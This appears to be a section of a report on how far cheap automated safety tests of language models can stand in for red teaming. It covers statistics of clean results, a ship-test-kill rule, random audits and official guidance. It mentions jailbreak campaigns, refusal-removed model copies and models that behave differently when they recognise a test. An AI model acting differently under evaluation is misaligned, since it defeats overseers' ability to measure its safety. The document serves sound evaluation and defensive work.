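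Passing a screen can be weak evidence that a model is robust. Suppose that 20 of 100 models are fragile, and a screen flags half of the fragile models and 10% of the robust ones.

| | Fragile | Robust | Share that are fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the screen | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Flagged | 10 | 8 | 56% |
| Passed | 10 | 72 | 12% |

In this example, a flag raises the probability that a model is fragile from 20% to 56%, while a pass lowers it only to 12%. The screen would have to catch 19 of the 20 fragile models to bring the probability among passing models below 2%. A flag isn't proof of fragility either, because eight of the 18 flagged models are robust. A confirmed universal jailbreak is much stronger evidence than a flag from a screen like this.

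#### What a clean result is worth

A good score can be strong evidence about how *often* a model fails. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that a model fails on a share *p* of requests or on half that share. A clean result on *n* independent requests is more likely under the lower rate by a factor of

((1 − *p*/2)/(1 − *p*))ⁿ.

With 520 requests, the factor is about 14 if *p* is 1% but only 1.3 if *p* is 0.1%. A benchmark of this size can therefore give useful evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

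Kaur also concludes that, for 520 requests and values of *p* above about 0.13%, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. If *p* is 1%, for example, the riskier model would fail 5.2 times on average and the safer one 2.6 times, so a single failure, like a clean result, favours the safer model. But if the question is whether anyone can obtain a particular harmful answer at all, one reproduced success proves that someone can, while a clean result is weak evidence that no one can.

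The value of a clean result depends on how well the test separates weak models from strong ones. In Kaur's illustration, a red-team campaign breaks 90% of weak models and 10% of strong ones, so a failed campaign is nine times as likely against a strong model as against a weak one. If *p* were 0.1%, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence. If the campaign also broke 85% of strong models, five failed campaigns in a row would be only 7.6 times as likely against a strong model as against a weak one.

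Kaur therefore recommends running the same attack on a model that evaluators know is breakable, as a positive control. An evaluator who can't break that model has learned little from failing to break a new one. Kaur also recommends counting an adaptive campaign as one trial however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones.

These proposals have practical problems. Evaluators rarely know how often their attack would break a strong model, because measuring this requires several models already known to be strong. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so success against the control may not carry over. Kaur's sample sizes depend on assumed failure rates and the assumption that requests are independent, and finding no failures in one set of requests does not limit the failure rate on others.

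### Schultzberg's ship, test or kill rule

Schultzberg proposes a rule for deciding which product changes can skip an A/B test, an experiment that gives the old and new versions to random groups of users. The team first runs a cheap automated evaluation, then does one of three things:

- It ships the change if the chance that the change has no benefit or does harm is at most α.
- It kills the change if the chance of a benefit is at most α.
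- It runs an A/B test on everything else.

The team estimates these chances from past changes that went through both tests. In Schultzberg's invented example, the product is a customer-support chatbot, and the outcome is the share of problems it resolves. Past changes raised the evaluation score by 0.5 percentage points on average and the outcome by 0.05 points. For a new change that raises the score by *x* points, the predicted effect on the outcome is

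0.05 + 0.093 × (*x* − 0.5),

with a standard deviation of 0.216 points around that prediction. If α is 10%, the team ships when the predicted effect is at least 1.28 standard deviations above zero. Solving for *x* gives a threshold of 2.94 points, and the matching threshold for killing a change is −3.02.

The team would ship 14% of changes without a test, kill 6% and test the other 80%. The evaluation therefore replaces only one test in five, even though it is a fairly good proxy, with a true R² of 0.6 across changes. If R² were 0.3, the shipping threshold would rise to 4.84 points and the team would ship fewer than 3% of changes without a test.

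#### The headline experiments

Schultzberg applied the rule to 183 headline changes from the website Upworthy, which had shown different headlines for the same article to random groups of readers and counted clicks. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Changes in this rating explained almost none of the variation in clicks, with an R² of 0.023 after correction for noise. The shipping threshold was 134 points, but the largest possible improvement was 100, so the rule required testing all 183 changes.

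Measurement noise can't explain the weak relationship, because Schultzberg had already corrected for it and both measurements were fairly reliable. The rating measured clarity, but a vague headline can attract more clicks than a clear one. The result is therefore a case where the rule prevented reliance on a poor proxy. It does not show that automated evaluations are poor proxies in general.

#### The assumptions

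The rule assumes that the next change comes from the same population as past ones and that the true effects follow a normal distribution. It also assumes that the errors in the two tests are unrelated and that the team knows how large they are. If these assumptions hold, at most 10% of shipped changes should fail to help. Schultzberg simulated what happens when some of them are false.

| Situation | R² across changes: true, estimated | Shipped changes that failed to help |
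|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 0.60, 0.61 | 5.2% |
| Errors in the two tests have a correlation of 0.5 | 0.60, 0.98 | 11.6% |
| One change in five follows a different, weaker relationship | 0.33, 0.34 | 26.2% |

Using the same judge for the proxy and the reference test can cause the second problem. The third problem is harder to notice because the estimated R² is almost exactly right.

A team can also mislead itself if it has run the costly test only on changes that passed the cheap one. In one of Schultzberg's examples, this selection raises the estimated R² from the true 0.6 to 1. A safety team that red-teams only the models with good refusal rates could make the same error.

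### Rare and severe harm from an adversary

Schultzberg built the rule for product metrics such as engagement and revenue, and three things change when the outcome is serious misuse.

First, the rule limits how often a shipped change fails to help, not how much harm it does. A company can accept a one-in-ten chance of slightly lowering revenue, but not of weakening its protection against biological weapons. Lowering α from 10% to 0.1% in the chatbot example would raise the shipping threshold from 2.94 to about 7.2 points, so only about one change in 700 would ship without a test. The calculation would also depend on the far tail of the normal distribution, which can hardly be checked against past data.

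The amount of evidence a clean result must provide also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur shows that if releasing an unsafe model is *L* times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is unsafe are *O* before testing, the evidence must favour safety by a factor of at least *L* × *O*. If *L* is 100 and the odds are even, it takes 915 clean answers to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. It takes 9,204 to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%, and 92,097 to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%.

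Second, safety teams have little data. Schultzberg's main example uses 200 past changes. When he simulated an α of 5% with only 100 past changes, one in five fitted rules exceeded the promised error rate. Ma and colleagues tested 18 merges and four repairs. Few published safety studies have results from both kinds of test for more modifications than that.

Third, attackers, unlike product users, look for cases in which the proxy is wrong, and they share what they find. Past and future attacks therefore don't come from one stable population. Red teaming is also less conclusive than an A/B test, because an A/B test measures the outcome the company cares about, while a red team finds only some of a model's weaknesses.

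For these reasons, a developer could adapt the rule to reject models or to decide which ones to test first. It should not use the rule to release a dangerous model without adaptive attacks and expert testing.

### Random audits

A developer that relies on a proxy stops running the costly test on models that pass the proxy. If the proxy then stops working for those models, the developer has no results that would reveal the failure.

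Schultzberg simulated this problem. After a certain date, large improvements in the evaluation score made the true outcome worse, as might happen if a team learned to satisfy the evaluation instead of users. The share of shipped changes that failed to help rose to 31%, although the rule was meant to keep it to at most 10%. Monitoring only the changes that still went to an A/B test detected the problem in 1.7% of simulated runs. Also testing a random 40% of the approved changes raised the detection rate to 96%.

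Evaluators have to pick the models they audit at random. If they audit only the models that look suspicious, the failure rate they find won't represent the others. In the invented example with 82 passing models, a random audit of ten would find at least one fragile model about 75% of the time, if the reference test catches every fragile model it is run on. The developer should also audit some models that the proxy rejects, to learn how often it rejects good ones.

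One advantage of safety audits over product audits is that a red team can attack a model before release, so the developer can find out that the proxy was wrong before any user is harmed. But a company that releases four major models a year has too few to learn from a random sample, so it should red-team all of them.

### When to validate again

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends regular reassessment because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were adequate at release. The same applies to a proxy, and some events should prompt a new validation at once:

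- Researchers publish a new family of attacks, or a much stronger attacking model becomes available.
- The developer changes the safeguards, the training method or the judge.
- The developer starts training models to improve the proxy score.
- New models score outside the range in the original study, for example with no failures at all.
- Audited models do worse than the proxy predicted.

As after any change of attacker, the new study should include some models from the old one.

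### Validation without labels

Some buyers have neither labelled answers nor past attack results. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) considers a Norwegian public agency that wants to compare models in Norwegian but has no suitable safety benchmark in that language. The paper's tool, SimpleAudit, uses one language model to question the target over several turns and another to grade the conversation. The paper proposes three checks on such a tool.

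One test of a metric is whether its scores separate a safety-trained model from a copy whose tendency to refuse has been removed. With reasonably capable models as questioner and judge, the AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00. A second test is whether the scores depend more on the target than on the testing models. The effect size (partial η²) was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the questioner and 0.25 for the judge.

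The third check is whether scores are stable when the test is repeated. For safety-trained models, single runs were typically 8.3 points from the ten-run average on a 100-point scale, which implies that a new average of ten runs would have a standard error of roughly three or four points. The average of nine runs was typically within 0.9 points of the average of ten, but this overstates the stability of the scores because the nine runs were among the ten. Removing one run from ten moves the average by a ninth of that run's distance from it, so the difference had to be about 8.3/9 = 0.9 points.

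Gautam and colleagues then compared two families of models, Borealis and Gemma 3, at four sizes on 36 scenarios. Borealis scored higher at every size, by 0.8 to 14.2 points, though the smallest gap could be due to noise. On scenarios about language, the two were nearly equal, and Borealis had more critical failures at three of the four sizes. The best Borealis model scored only 43.7 out of 100 and failed critically in 15.3% of scenarios. An agency could use these results to choose between the two families, but not to conclude that either is safe.

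The checks are useful mainly for rejecting bad tools. A simple count of refusal phrases would probably pass all three, because it is repeatable and easily separates a model that refuses from one that doesn't, but it measures harm poorly. Gautam and colleagues say that their contrast covers only refusal training, and that they have not compared the scores with human judgement or tried the checks on deliberately bad tools. They also found that a very strong questioner pushed even the safety-trained models towards the bottom of the scale and erased the differences between them, so a questioner that is good at finding weaknesses can be a poor choice for comparing models.

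### Official guidance

Official guidance says more about how to collect evidence than about when a cheap metric is enough. UK AISI's principles, published in February 2025, have five steps. A developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it is considering, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether all this is sufficient. Fixed tests count as evidence alongside red teaming and automated attacks, and outside parties should gather or review some of the evidence. The principles don't specify how well a fixed test must predict the results of red teaming or automated attacks.

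UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. A safety case suits a high-risk release better than a single score because it requires the developer to explain why each piece of evidence supports the conclusion.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is draft voluntary guidance for running benchmarks on language models, and was open for comment until March 2026. NIST acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". A July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) leaves out safeguard testing and red teaming, including automated refusal tests. It also leaves out how to interpret results, so developers can't use it to decide whether a refusal rate is good enough.

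GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, which is not official guidance, recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks along with how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how often the safeguards block harmless requests. It also recommends that companies report separate results for each major way they offer a model, since the safeguards may differ. For example, a single figure for Claude Fable 5.1 would have hidden the gap between its API and claude.ai results.
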